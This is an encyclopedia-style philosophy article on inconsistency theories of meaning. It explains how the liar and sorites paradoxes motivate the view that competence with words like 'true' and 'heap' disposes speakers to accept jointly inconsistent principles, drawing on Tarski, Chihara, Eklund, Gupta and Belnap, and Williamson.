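# Inconsistency Theories of Meaning: When Competence with a Word Requires Accepting Principles That Cannot All Be True

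## Two paradoxes and the idea of an inconsistent language

An inconsistency theory of meaning is the view that understanding certain words involves a disposition to accept principles that cannot all be true. A principle here is anything a speaker can accept or reject: a sentence, a schema that generates sentences, or a rule of inference. The usual example is the word "true", and the usual evidence is the liar paradox, which philosophers have discussed since antiquity. The other main example is vague words such as "heap", "bald" and "red". In *Meaning-Constitutivity*, Eklund (2007) lists Michael Dummett, Charles Chihara, Stephen Yablo, Jody Azzouni, Douglas Patterson, Kevin Scharp and himself as defenders of such views. The views come in several kinds, but all of them start from the same two arguments.

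### The liar

The logician Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, began from a sentence nobody finds puzzling. "Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The left side of that equivalence contains a name of the sentence (the sentence in quotation marks), and the right side contains the sentence itself. Put any other sentence in its place and the result looks just as safe. The general pattern is the T-schema, also known as the disquotation schema:

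"S" is true if and only if S.

Tarski called each instance a partial definition of truth, because it explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. He wanted to use "true" in a way that let a speaker assert every instance.

If L is the name of the sentence "L is not true", a contradiction follows in eight lines. Apart from the T-schema, the argument uses only elementary logic: modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, infer B), reductio (if an assumption leads to a contradiction, reject the assumption), and the substitution of one name for another name of the same thing.

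| Line | Statement | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L is the sentence "L is not true". | The naming of L |
| 2 | "L is not true" is true if and only if L is not true. | T-schema, with "L is not true" for S |
| 3 | L is true if and only if L is not true. | Substitution, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Suppose that L is true. | Assumption |
| 5 | Then L is not true. | Modus ponens, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | So L is not true. | Reductio: 5 contradicts 4, so the assumption goes |
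| 7 | So L is true. | Modus ponens, from 3 and 6 |
| 8 | L is true and L is not true. | Conjunction of 6 and 7 |

It is hard to block line 1 by forbidding sentences that refer to themselves. Tarski got the effect of line 1 by referring to a sentence by its page and line number. In an example from Charles Parsons, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), a person who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" may not know that the room is 101. The same contradiction follows without obvious self-reference if Max asserts only that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes asserts only that Max's claim is not true.

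Another common reply, that L is neither true nor false, does not block the derivation, which never assumes that every sentence is one or the other. Anyone who gives this reply accepts line 6, since a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, and line 7 follows from line 6. The remaining possible sources of the problem are the T-schema and the logic. Eklund (2000) writes in *Paradoxes and the Foundations of Semantics and Metaphysics* that a widely accepted diagnosis puts the fault in the T-schema, though he adds that people have to remind themselves that the argument relies on it.

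### The heap

The sorites paradox (from the Greek word for a heap) needs no odd sentences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* has a version with ten thousand grains, which in slightly tidied form runs:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap.
2. For every number n, if n + 1 grains make a heap, then n grains make a heap.
3. Therefore one grain makes a heap.

Premise 2 implies that if 10,000 grains make a heap, 9,999 do. By modus ponens, 9,999 grains make a heap. Premise 2 also implies that if 9,999 grains make a heap, 9,998 do, and so on down. After 9,999 uses of modus ponens, we conclude that a single grain makes a heap.

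Dummett (1975), in *Wang's Paradox*, examined the possible responses to the paradox, using the reverse of this argument: 0 is small, and if n is small then n + 1 is small, so every number is small. Denying that mathematical induction holds for vague words does not help, because a long chain of single steps reaches any particular number without induction. Dummett thought it desperate to reject modus ponens, or the rule that takes us from "every n" to a particular n, since those rules seem to fix what "if" and "every" mean. And if a chain of valid steps can fail to be valid, it is unclear what a proof is.

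So premise 2 again looks suspect. By classical logic, if it is false, there is a number n such that n + 1 grains make a heap and n grains do not, which seems absurd. Dummett noticed that giving up classical logic helps little. Suppose we merely go down the list of conditionals and report whether we are prepared to accept each one. Unless we end up with a one-grain heap, there must be a first conditional that we decline. At that point we accept that the larger pile is a heap but are not prepared to accept that the pile with one grain fewer is a heap, which is almost as bad as a sharp boundary.

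Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, named the property behind premise 2 "tolerance". Suppose a large enough change in some respect, such as the number of grains for "heap" or hairs for "bald", can turn something that is F into something that is not. The predicate F is tolerant in that respect if some positive amount of change is never enough to affect whether it applies. One grain seems to be such an amount for "heap". But a predicate cannot be tolerant if a series of steps that small connects something it applies to with something it doesn't, and such a series nearly always exists.

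The word "heap" may seem merely unsettled rather than tolerant. Wright illustrated this doubt with two neighbouring states that have never agreed on where their border runs. It doesn't follow that a single pace can never take a traveller across it. Perhaps speakers have likewise never decided where heaps stop, in which case the rules have a gap, and no rule generates a contradiction.

He answered that the point of these words depends on their tolerance. If someone orders a heap of sand, it would be absurd if filling the order depended on counting the grains. We apply "heap" by casual observation, so differences we cannot detect that way should not matter. We learn "red" from samples that we have to remember, so differences too slight to remember should not matter either. "Child" and "adolescent" carry different rights and duties, and it would be unfair to base these on a difference of one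 heartbeat in age.

Eklund doubts the argument about heaps, because casual observation may settle every case anyone cares about, which would tell us little about the rest. He finds the argument about "looks red" more convincing. A row of colour patches can run from red to orange so gradually that no observer can tell any patch from its neighbour. If looking alone is supposed to decide whether a patch looks red, it is hard to see how one of two indistinguishable patches could look red and the other not, yet the first patch in the row looks red and the last looks orange.

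Wright argued against what he called the governing view, which assumes that using language correctly is a matter of following rules and that competent speakers can discover those rules by reflecting on their own practice. Such reflection turns up rules that no consistent behaviour could obey, yet people use "red" and "heap" informatively and mostly consistently. He therefore concluded that the governing view was at fault, not that speakers follow contradictory rules. In a later essay that borrows Dummett's title, *‘Wang’s Paradox’* (2007), he again rejected the idea that vague language is incoherent and described the competent use of vague words as, in a certain sense, unprincipled. An inconsistency theorist can therefore use Wright's evidence but has to resist his conclusion. That is easier with "true", because people can state the T-schema and readily recognise it as a principle of their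 own.

### Tarski's claim and Burge's objection

In both paradoxes, a general principle has countless instances that nobody would question. Speakers believe the principle because of what they take the word to mean, not because they have surveyed sentences or piles of sand. If somebody said that "Snow is white" is true although snow is not white, we would wonder whether he understood "true". Eklund observes that we would also think a person who was not puzzled by the paradoxes had failed to grasp something. A natural explanation is that the word itself is at fault, though he concedes that others are possible.

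Tarski came close to saying so. He called a language semantically closed if it contains names for its own expressions and a word "true" that applies to its own sentences, and if speakers can assert in it all the sentences that fix the proper use of "true". Any semantically closed language in which ordinary logic holds is inconsistent, by the argument in the table. Tarski would not change the logic, so he recommended that scientists avoid such languages and discuss the truth of sentences in one language (the object language) using a richer one (the metalanguage).

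English appears to be semantically closed. *Tarski, Frege and the Liar Paradox* quotes Tarski's earlier monograph on truth, where he wrote that the antinomies "seem to provide a proof" that any universal language with normal logic is inconsistent. A universal language is one in which people can in principle say whatever they can say at all. By 1944 he was more careful. A formal language has exact rules for which sentences its users may assert, so one can check whether those sentences include a contradiction. Tarski held that the question of whether everyday language is consistent has no exact meaning, because everyday language has no such rules. He would "only risk the guess" that a precisely specified language as close as possible to our own would be inconsistent.

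The meaning of the bolder claim isn't obvious. If an inconsistent predicate is one that is meaningless or false of everything, then "true" is not inconsistent, since "Snow is white" is true. If the claim means that some contradictions in English are true, then by classical logic it implies that every English sentence is true. Scott Soames raised this objection to the view he attributed to Tarski.

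Tyler Burge (1979), whom Eklund quotes, objected to calling a natural language inconsistent. People put forward theories, which have postulates, and formal systems have axioms, but "Natural languages per se do not postulate or assert anything." English contains both "Snow is white" and "Snow is not white", but this is no more a contradiction than a library containing both sentences.

Eklund agrees that Burge is right on the ordinary understanding of "language" and "inconsistent", but replies that the phrase "inconsistent language" can be given a sense that keeps what was attractive in Tarski's idea. An expression's meaning-constitutive principles are those that a person is disposed to accept by virtue of understanding it. A language is inconsistent in Eklund's sense when the meaning-constitutive principles for its expressions are jointly inconsistent, which does not require the language to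 assert anything.

The phrase "even and odd", which no number satisfies, does not by itself make English inconsistent under this definition. To understand "even" is to accept that a number is even if and only if it is divisible by 2, and to understand "odd" is to accept that a number is odd if and only if it is not. Together, these principles imply that a number is both even and odd if and only if it both is and is not divisible by 2. That is consistent, and true, because there are no such numbers. The phrase would be inconsistent in Eklund's sense only if understanding it also involved accepting something which implied that some number is both even and odd.

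Part of Burge's objection survives the new definition. Almost every adult English speaker believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody would count that belief as part of the meaning of "sun". The T-schema could be treated in the same way, as a popular theory about truth that happens to be mistaken. The inconsistency would then be in people's beliefs, as Burge holds, and not in English. Eklund's reply works only if accepting the T-schema is more tightly connected with understanding "true" than a widespread belief is with the words used to express it.

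### Competence, semantic value and "analytic"

A person is usually called competent with an expression if she understands it well enough to use it with its customary meaning. She may do this by deferring to other people. Hilary Putnam gave the example of his own use of "elm", which had its ordinary meaning because he could rely on others. Full competence is competence without such deference.

A word's semantic value is what it contributes to the truth or falsity of sentences, which is different from what a speaker understands by the word. We can think of a predicate's semantic value as a set. For example, the semantic value of "even" is the set of even numbers, and "Six is even" is true because six belongs to that set.

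In these terms, the paradoxes are proofs that certain sets do not exist. No set of numbers contains 10,000, lacks 1, and contains n whenever it contains n + 1. There is also no set that makes every instance of the T-schema true when "true" stands for membership in it, because the instance for L would require L to belong to the set if and only if it did not. So whatever the semantic values of "heap" and "true" are, the principles that speakers find compelling are not all true of them.

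Philosophers have long used the word "analytic" for principles that seem to come with the meaning of an expression, such as "All bachelors are unmarried". Eklund, following Paul Boghossian and Jamie Tappenden, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the metaphysical sense, an analytic sentence is true by virtue of its meaning. In the epistemic sense, people are justified in believing an analytic sentence solely by virtue of their competence with its words. The two are easy to confuse because, if meaning alone made a sentence true, grasping the meaning might well be enough to know that it is true.

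Boghossian and Tappenden both argued that the epistemic notion of analyticity, which concerns knowledge, can be separated from the metaphysical one, and, among other things, that only the epistemic notion makes sense. Tappenden allowed that a sentence could be epistemically analytic without being true, though he thought it could never be false. Eklund goes further and holds that epistemically analytic sentences can contradict one another.

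Boghossian and Tappenden were concerned with what competence justifies a speaker in believing. Eklund's thesis is slightly different, because it is about what competence disposes her to accept when she sees no evidence against it. A disposition to accept something is not yet a reason to believe it, so Eklund's claim is easier to defend, since he does not have to show that anybody is justified in believing a set of principles that entails a contradiction.

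Philosophers ordinarily use "analytic" in a way that implies "true". So if the usual diagnoses of the paradoxes are right, neither the T-schema nor the tolerance principle for "looks red" is analytic, even though they seem to be part of what "true" and "looks red" mean. An inconsistency theorist has to explain how competence with a word could lead a speaker to accept a principle that is not true.

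## How Chihara and Eklund explain inconsistent meaning

In *The Semantic Paradoxes* (1979), Chihara argued that people find the T-schema compelling because it expresses conventions that give "true" its meaning, and that these conventions lead to contradiction. Eklund agrees with most of this, but replaces the conventions with dispositions that speakers have because they understand the word.

### The secretaries' club

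Chihara distinguished two problems that a paradox presents. In a passage that Eklund quotes, he described the diagnostic problem as that of "pinpointing what is deceiving us" and, if possible, explaining how and why the deception came about. The preventative problem is to devise languages and logical systems that keep the useful features of a concept such as truth without allowing the paradox to arise. Tarski's advice to scientists about metalanguages addresses the preventative problem. A logician who follows it has a safe truth predicate, but the advice does not explain why someone who has never heard of a metalanguage finds every line of the liar argument convincing.

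To show what a diagnosis looks like, Chihara invented a club. Hawthorn (1983), in *The Liar and Theories of Truth*, retells the story. In a certain community, several clubs do not let their own secretaries join. The secretaries resent this and found a club of their own, Sec Lib, with the following rule:

A person is eligible to join Sec Lib if and only if she is a secretary of a club that she is not eligible to join.

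The rule causes no trouble until Sec Lib hires a secretary, Ms. Fineline, who works for no other club and applies for membership. If she is eligible, then by the rule she is secretary of some club she is not eligible to join. Sec Lib is the only club she works for, so she is not eligible. If she is not eligible, she is secretary of a club she is not eligible to join, namely Sec Lib, so by the rule she is eligible. She is therefore eligible if and only if she is not.

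The contradiction follows from the rule together with two facts: Ms. Fineline is secretary of Sec Lib, and she is secretary of no other club. Anyone can check the facts, so Chihara concluded that the rule is false. The rule had seemed fine because a club's founders can normally make an eligibility rule true just by declaring it, and because this one gives a clear answer about everyone except Ms. Fineline. Whether there is a contradiction depends on who holds which job. If she had also been secretary of a second club that excluded her, she would have been eligible for Sec Lib on that ground, and nobody would have noticed a problem.

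Hawthorn mentions Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the people in his town who do not shave themselves. The puzzle about who shaves the barber goes away once we see that no such barber can exist. This solution doesn't work for Ms. Fineline, because a club could hire her. Once it does, no list of eligible people satisfies the rule, just as no set of sentences satisfies the T-schema.

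### Conventions that nobody laid down

Chihara's diagnosis of the liar is similar. As Hawthorn reports it, Chihara used a restricted version of the T-schema: if a sentence consists of a name followed by "is not true", then it is true if and only if the sentence with that name is not true. Applied to the liar sentence L, this implies that L is true if and only if L is not true. Giving a sentence a name is harmless, so the principle must be false. Unlike the secretaries' rule, the T-schema was never chosen by anyone, so Chihara also had to explain how people came to believe it.

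People might have learned the schema from experience, by noticing that sentences were true exactly when things were as they described. Chihara thought that this could not explain why the schema is so attractive, or why people resist giving it up. A single black swan is enough to make people stop believing that all swans are white, but someone who sees the liar argument for the first time usually suspects a trick in it and goes on believing the schema.

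Chihara connected the empirical account with what he called the consistency view, which requires a correct theory of truth to be "consistent with all known facts". The theories logicians have built to meet this requirement are complicated. If one of them stated what we mean by "true", it would be extremely hard to see how the human species first learned the concept, or how each person learns it from other speakers. The T-schema is easy to learn, so he proposed that it expresses the accepted conventions that give "true" its meaning, even though those conventions are inconsistent.

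Eklund reports that Chihara also compared "true" with a new predicate, "true\*", introduced by stipulating that it satisfies the T-schema. Chihara argued that "true\*" would mean essentially the same as "true". If he is right, an ordinary word can have essentially the same meaning as a word whose only definition is inconsistent.

The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks. People follow grammatical rules that they cannot state, so speakers can learn complicated rules. A theory of which sentences are true also need not describe what speakers have in mind. Hawthorn agreed with Chihara that something like the T-schema is the principle about truth that we learn and believe, or at least part of it, but he denied that it is a convention for using the word. He compared it to what Putnam called a stereotype. The stereotype of a zebra is a black and white striped animal like a horse, but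 there may be zebras without stripes, and we can't find out whether there are by reflecting on the stereotype. Similarly, he thought our principles about truth are hasty generalisations from central cases that leave out the tricky ones. This would explain why the T-schema is easy to learn and hard to doubt. Chihara's argument supports a claim about what people learn, but he needs a further argument to support a claim about what the word means.

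Chihara also thought that his diagnosis passed "a formidable test" that few earlier proposals could. The test is to say whether L is true. Anyone who answers that L is not true has asserted L, and has to explain why L isn't true. According to Hawthorn, Chihara's own answer is that L both is and is not true. But Eklund takes Chihara to agree that no contradiction in English is true, and if so, his answer is best read as a report of the two verdicts that the conventions license. On either reading, the test is less formidable than Chihara supposed. As Hawthorn points out, people who notice the contradiction admit that they are puzzled and don't know what to say, rather than proudly holding on to both verdicts because the meaning of "true" commits them to both.

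Chihara argues that an inconsistent concept can still be useful, though some philosophers disagree. Charles Parsons objected that to suppose our language inconsistent is to attribute to ourselves "an incoherent conceptual apparatus". Chihara replied that the club's rule can't help us decide whether Ms. Fineline is eligible but is perfectly adequate for deciding whether Joe Schmoe is. The liar paradox is also very unlikely to cause difficulty for someone calculating a rocket's trajectory. Hawthorn adds the philosopher J. L. Mackie's comparison to a car that is likely to explode at ninety miles an hour but can be driven with perfect confidence at lower speeds.

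Hawthorn found this plausible as a description of practice, but thought it did not explain what justifies the practice. A long-standing member of Sec Lib can't justify her membership just by citing the club's rule, because the rule is false. The club would no doubt keep its existing members and write a better rule, but it would be relying on customs other than the original rule. Likewise, if the T-schema is false, nobody can justify calling "Grass is green" true just by citing the schema, and we still need to know the correct conditions for being true. He also argued that Chihara's conventions would justify calling any sentence both true and not true. The logicians Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap later pressed this objection using Curry's paradox, a relative of the liar.

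### What Eklund says against Chihara

Eklund sees himself as basically agreeing with Chihara, but he thinks Chihara's distinction between the two problems depends too much on Chihara's own theory. Chihara speaks of a paradox as arising within a language. Philosophers who reject the inconsistency theory can take this to mean only that speakers tend to fall for the paradoxical argument. They can then leave the diagnostic problem to psychologists, just as explaining a particular visual illusion is not a philosopher's job.

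The preventative problem has a similar defect, since it suggests that we must reform our language to avoid the paradox. If no contradiction in English is true, a consistent account of what "true" applies to may describe English as it already is, with nothing to reform. Eklund would rather distinguish the problem of accounting for the liar in the language we have from the problem of improving that language. People can accept this distinction whatever they think about the source of the paradox.

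A more serious problem is that Chihara did not explain what it means for a convention to govern a word when nobody has stated the convention. The comparison with "true\*" does not help much, because somebody did state the T-schema as the rule for "true\*". At best, it shows that "true" is like such a predicate in some important respects, without identifying them. If a convention governing "true" has to be an analytic truth about truth, then the T-schema is not one, because it has untrue instances. Eklund also considers a weaker reading, on which a convention is something that all speakers take to be true and never contradict when they use the word competently. But people familiar with the liar can reasonably reject some instances of the T-schema and still understand "true".

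Chihara's later explanation does not settle the matter either. In 1984 he explained the liar and similar paradoxes by saying that something "appears to have been made true by fiat or convention". This fits the secretaries, who assumed that declaring their rule made it true. But Eklund notes that a defender of the consistency view can accept this explanation and say that people are misled in every such case by an ordinary false belief that all stipulations are true by fiat. That belief could be false without anything being wrong with the meaning of "true".

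Eklund therefore proposes that the conventions governing "true" are its meaning-constitutive principles, the ones that competent speakers are disposed to accept. This gives Chihara's claim definite content. The disposition is defeasible, meaning that other evidence can override it, so someone can study the liar paradox, reject an instance of the T-schema and still be competent.

### Culprits and pull

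Eklund developed this idea in "Inconsistent Languages", the first chapter of his dissertation, and reused the title for a 2002 paper. He calls the untrue premises and invalid steps in an unsound argument its culprits. An unsound argument exerts pull if and only if speakers' competence disposes them to accept its culprits. Many tempting mistakes do not exert pull in this sense. After five tails in a row, people are often tempted to conclude that the coin is due to land heads, but understanding "coin" and "heads" does not dispose anyone to think so.

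Eklund thinks that a speaker shows a lack of competence if she refuses to accept the culprit when she knows of no evidence against it. Refusing because she has seen that it leads to a contradiction doesn't show a lack of competence, and if anything it shows skill in logic.

Båve (2017), in *Trivial Languages*, makes the definition more exact. A speaker is disposed to accept a principle in virtue of her competence if she is competent with some expression and competence with that expression requires being disposed to accept the principle. If the principle is a sentence, she is disposed to accept it when she considers it and nothing inhibits her. If it is a rule of inference, she is disposed to accept the conclusion when she accepts the premises, considers both premises and conclusion, and nothing inhibits her. Accepting is a psychological state, unlike assenting, which is an outward act. It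 is like believing, except that its object is a sentence and not a proposition.

On Båve's formulation, the inconsistency theory makes two claims:

1. There are derivations of contradictions in which every principle is one that speakers are disposed to accept merely in virtue of their competence with certain expressions.
2. Speakers are also disposed, in virtue of their competence with "and" and "not", to reject contradictions.

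The second claim deliberately omits the word "merely" because understanding "not" or "and" alone does not dispose a speaker to reject a contradiction. She has to combine her understanding of both in a short piece of reasoning. The theory needs the second claim because otherwise a competent speaker could follow the derivation to the end and accept the result without any conflict, as dialetheists recommend. If both claims are true, there are sentences that a speaker can come to accept, and can also come to reject, just by exercising her competence.

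Eklund sometimes sets two conditions for a principle to be meaning-constitutive. In the abstract of his dissertation, he says that competence with the words must dispose us to accept the principle, and that the principle must constrain what the words refer to. Their semantic values must make it true, or as nearly true as possible. The arguments for pull concern only the first condition.

Other inconsistency theorists describe the psychology differently. Patterson holds that competence consists in "cognizing" an inconsistent theory of truth, while Kirk Ludwig holds that the correct theory of meaning for our language mentions such a theory but does not entail it. Båve argues that both views are compatible with the claim about dispositions, and that Patterson even seems committed to it. According to Patterson, cognizing the theory gives a speaker something like a perceptual impression that "Snow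 is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On the standard analysis, if something seems true to you, you are disposed to believe it. An inconsistency theory that left out the disposition would have difficulty explaining why we find the paradoxes convincing, and explaining this is one of the main reasons for having such a theory.

### Why the faulty steps seem to come with the meaning

When we call a sentence true, we mean that things are as the sentence describes. Eklund points out that we also convey this by simply asserting the sentence. So it seems to follow from the meaning of "true" that, for any sentence S, S and "S is true" are both true or both untrue. The row of colour patches is a parallel case. It seems to follow from the meaning of "looks red" that if one of two indistinguishable patches looks red, the other does too, yet this claim has to be false.

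Eklund argues that we cannot infer that a principle is true from the fact that the meaning of a word requires it to be true. He uses the reasoning that Soames attributed to Tarski. The meaning of "true" requires the T-schema to be valid, so it is valid, and so there are true contradictions. But the meanings of "true" and "not" also appear to require that there be no true contradictions, so by the same reasoning there are none. If the meanings of our words impose conflicting requirements, some of those requirements go unmet. Eklund concludes that such a requirement amounts to a disposition. If the meaning of "true" requires the T-schema to be valid, it follows only that competent speakers are disposed to accept it.

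A critic could reply that if competence disposes us to accept the T-schema, perhaps this only shows that the fault lies in some other principle. Eklund concedes that strictly disproving this would require going through every possible diagnosis. But the T-schema is the obvious candidate for the faulty principle. If competence disposes us to accept even that, it very probably disposes us to accept the less likely candidates too, such as modus ponens. The critic's reply appeals mainly to people who already assume that competence could never lead us to accept something untrue.

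Eklund thinks there is no good reason for that assumption. According to conceptual-role theories of meaning, for example, understanding a word consists in having the right dispositions to form beliefs and make inferences. Proponents typically add that all these inferences preserve truth, but the basic idea does not require this. They also have an independent reason to make the dispositions defeasible. Philosophers have long disagreed about certain laws of logic, and it would be absurd to say that in each such dispute either someone does not understand the words or the two sides speak different languages. It is better to say that both sides are disposed to accept the law, but one has found what it takes to be a reason against it.

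This answers the charge that pull is impossible, but does not show that pull exists. A principle can seem to come with a word's meaning because it does, or because we learned it early and have never seen it fail. Hawthorn's comparison with stereotypes gives the second explanation.

### Puzzlement and truth conditions

Eklund also argues from the impression that a person who is not puzzled by the paradoxes has missed something. This is a separate argument because it does not depend on which step is wrong. Suppose a student reads the derivation of the liar paradox, says that one of the lines must be wrong, and sees nothing odd about this. He has found no reason to reject any particular line, but he is not inclined to accept them all. If competence disposes speakers to accept every premise and step, then the student lacks competence with one of the words.

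This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The student may understand "true" perfectly well but fail to see how the steps of the argument fit together, or he may have no patience for such arguments. Eklund claims only that his explanation is straightforward. A logician who has worked on the liar for years may not feel puzzled either, but she is not a counterexample, because she has found what she takes to be evidence against one of the steps.

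Eklund's main complaint about other work on the paradoxes is that it does not address this puzzlement. The usual proposals are accounts of truth conditions, that is, of what it would take for the sentences in the argument to be true. Degree theorists, for instance, hold that truth comes in degrees, so that "This patch looks red" can be slightly less true of each patch than of the one before. He argues that no such account can explain why the paradoxes exert pull, if they do:

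1. If every premise in the paradox were true and every step valid, the argument would be sound.
2. It is not sound, so the truth conditions of its sentences do not make every premise true and every step valid.
3. Therefore knowing these truth conditions does not require a speaker to accept the culprit, even when she sees no evidence against it.
4. If the paradox exerts pull, competence does dispose her to accept the culprit.
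5. So if the paradox exerts pull, there is more to competence than knowing truth conditions.

For Eklund, someone who knows the truth conditions might still be misled by the paradox, just as people make mistakes about many things they understand. But her mistake would not be part of understanding the sentences.

Line 4 assumes that competence is what makes the culprit attractive, so the argument cannot convince someone who doubts this. Such a person can reply that explaining the attraction is a job for psychologists, as Eklund allows Chihara's opponents to do. A degree theorist can even suggest an explanation, since on her theory each step from one patch to the next is very nearly true and so is easily mistaken for true. It is less clear what the corresponding explanation would be for the liar, where a single instance of the T-schema produces the contradiction.

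The dispute affects how we respond to the paradox. Båve points out that if no principles are meaning-constitutive, an ordinary solution to the liar does not differ in kind from a revision of an empirical theory, since we would just be correcting a false belief about truth. Saying that we ought to revise our concepts makes sense only if some of what we accept is part of the concepts themselves.

### Meaning from an inconsistent stipulation

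Chihara's "true\*" is also the basis for a more direct argument. Eklund imagines a language like English, except that its speakers introduced "and", "not" and the other logical words by stipulating that they satisfy the rules of classical logic, and introduced "true" by stipulating that every instance of the T-schema holds. Speakers can also use the language to refer to its own sentences. The liar argument shows that no words could satisfy all of these stipulations, so the stipulations fail. Even so, the language could work very much as English does. Its speakers could call a witness's statement true, disagree about whether it was, and find out, so it would be strange to conclude that they have been talking nonsense.

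The speakers may never discover the inconsistency, or they may discover it and keep teaching the words with the same stipulations. In either case the words have meanings, and Eklund holds that the stipulations at least partly determine them. To explain how a stipulation that fails could do this, he says that a speaker of this language understands the words only if she is disposed to accept the stipulations, and that the words refer to whatever comes closest to making the stipulations true.

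In a remark Eklund quotes, Yablo supports the same conclusion by distinguishing definitions from assertions. To define a word is to state a rule or policy for using it. Unlike an inconsistent assertion, an inconsistent rule is not false, and it may be correct in the sense that it matches what speakers intend the word to mean.

This argument shows that a word can have a meaning even though the rules that introduced it are inconsistent. It does not show that "true" is such a word, because nobody introduced "true" by stipulation. To apply the conclusion to English, we need to know that English speakers treat the T-schema the way the imaginary speakers treat their stipulation.

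### Circular definitions and the revision theory

In *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993), Gupta and Belnap proposed a theory that sounds similar. Two sentences are materially equivalent if they are either both true or both untrue. Gupta and Belnap hold that S and "S is true" are always equivalent by definition but not always materially equivalent. One might think that this is Eklund's view in other words. Eklund (2008), in *Reply to Beall and Priest*, uses one of their own examples to show that it isn't:

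x is G =def x is F, or x is both H and not G.

This definition is circular, because G appears on both sides. For example, let F be "is a founder of Sec Lib" and let H be "is a secretary". Founders are then G, and people who are neither founders nor secretaries are not G. Most people fall into one of these two groups, so the definition works for them.

Ms. Fineline is a secretary but not a founder. If she is G, then since she is not a founder, she must be a secretary who is not G, which is a contradiction. So she is not G. But then she is a secretary who is not G, so by the definition she is G.

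This argument treats the definition as an "if and only if" statement. Gupta and Belnap say that we should treat it as a rule that allows us to pass from the left side to the right side and back again. We begin with a hypothesis about who is G, use it to evaluate the right side, and so get a new verdict about who is G. We can then apply the rule again to the new verdict. Starting from the hypothesis that nobody is G, the results are as follows:

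| Stage | A founder | Neither founder nor secretary | Ms. Fineline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | not G | not G | not G |
| After one application | G | not G | G |
| After two applications | G | not G | not G |
| After three applications | G | not G | G |

The verdict about the founder is settled after one application of the rule, while the verdict about Ms. Fineline changes with every application. She is never both G and not G at the same stage. When the rule takes us from "not G" to "G", the new verdict replaces the earlier one. The liar sentence behaves the same way. According to Gupta and Belnap, we derive a contradiction from it only because we wrongly assume that sentences equivalent by definition must be materially equivalent.

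Eklund explains the difference in terms of obligations. When we use a word with a certain meaning, we take on obligations to use it in certain ways, though he cautions against taking talk of rules here too literally. On the inconsistency theory, a fully competent speaker is like someone who has made promises that she cannot keep together. On the revision theory, her obligations need only include accepting that S and "S is true" are equivalent by definition, which she can do even for the liar sentence. If she derives a contradiction, she has gone beyond what the meaning of "true" licenses, whereas for Eklund she has done what its meaning disposes her to do. The two ideas are compatible, and he thinks an earlier theory of Hans Herzberger's may combine them.

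Yablo's theory shows how easily a theory can cross from one view to the other. Yablo calls his view an inconsistency theory, but on Eklund's reading, his rules for "true" lead a speaker back and forth between opposite verdicts about the liar sentence and never allow both at once. A speaker who derived a contradiction would have misapplied the rules, so the liar would not exert pull. Eklund also finds no explanation in Yablo of why each new verdict should replace the previous one. Letting the speaker keep both verdicts would not solve the problem, because ordinary logic would then allow her to derive any sentence, and no verdict would be stable.

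Gupta and Belnap need to explain why we make the mistake they attribute to us. People who meet the T-schema for the first time take "if and only if" in its ordinary sense and find the schema obvious, which fits Eklund's theory better than Gupta and Belnap's. But the two kinds of equivalence differ only in unusual cases such as the liar, so speakers may never have needed to distinguish them. To decide between these explanations, we need to know whether someone could fully understand "true" without being disposed to accept the stronger equivalence.

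## Must a competent speaker be disposed to accept the principles?

On Eklund's theory, competence with "true" requires a disposition to accept the T-schema. The theory would therefore be false if even one person could fully understand the word without that disposition.

In *Meaning-Constitutivity*, Eklund approached the question by leaving a blank in the theory. Competence with the words in a principle requires a speaker to stand in some relation to that principle. He considered four candidates for the relation:

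1. The speaker believes the principle, perhaps tacitly.
2. She is disposed to believe it.
3. Her language faculty contains a theory of meaning that includes it.
4. It seems true to her.

He thinks there are difficulties with all four, but that the inconsistency theory can do without settling on any of them.

### Belief and the disposition to believe

If competence required believing the principles, that would explain why the paradoxes are attractive, since anyone who understood the words would already believe the principle responsible. But people who know the liar paradox often stop believing some instance of the T-schema, so on this view hardly any expert on truth would fully understand "true".

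The obvious repair is to require only a disposition to believe the principles, which the expert's knowledge of the paradox can override. Eklund admits that a critic can reasonably object that someone who had lost the disposition altogether would still be competent. He could reply that such a person is competent only in the way Putnam was with "elm", by relying on other speakers. He thinks this reply might work but doesn't base his argument on it.

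Belief is also too weak a requirement. Suppose a speaker believes that all bachelors are unmarried and that all bachelors are less than four metres tall. If she sees no difference in kind between these two claims, she does not seem fully competent with "bachelor", although she believes everything she should. So the relation between competent speakers and the principles must allow for people who reject a principle, but it must also involve more than belief.

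### An expert who rejects modus ponens

Timothy Williamson used cases of expert disagreement to attack conceptual-role theories in general. One of his cases is the logician Vann McGee, who argued in 1985 that modus ponens is not valid for the English "if". McGee's best-known example concerns the American presidential election of 1980. Polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to accept two premises:

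1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
2. A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan does not win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter was the candidate most likely to beat Reagan.

Even if McGee is wrong and modus ponens is valid, it would be absurd to say that he doesn't understand "if". Yet if any inference is constitutive of the meaning of "if", modus ponens surely is. Williamson concluded that understanding a word does not require accepting any particular inference. Any other mistaken rejection of a basic law of logic would support the same argument.

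Williamson made the same point with "Every vixen is a vixen". He imagined a man called Peter who thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there are Fs, and who also believes a conspiracy theory that there are no foxes. Peter therefore rejects the sentence. Another man, Stephen, has a theory of vagueness on which borderline cases make the sentence neither true nor false, so he doesn't accept it either. Both seem to understand "every" and "vixen".

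Many philosophers find these cases convincing. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* calls Williamson's argument devastating against strict links, on which a person understands the words if and only if she assents to the sentence. Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, also thinks Williamson is right to question whether competence requires accepting a certain sentence as true, but she distinguishes this doubt from his broader claim that competence and belief have no internal connection.

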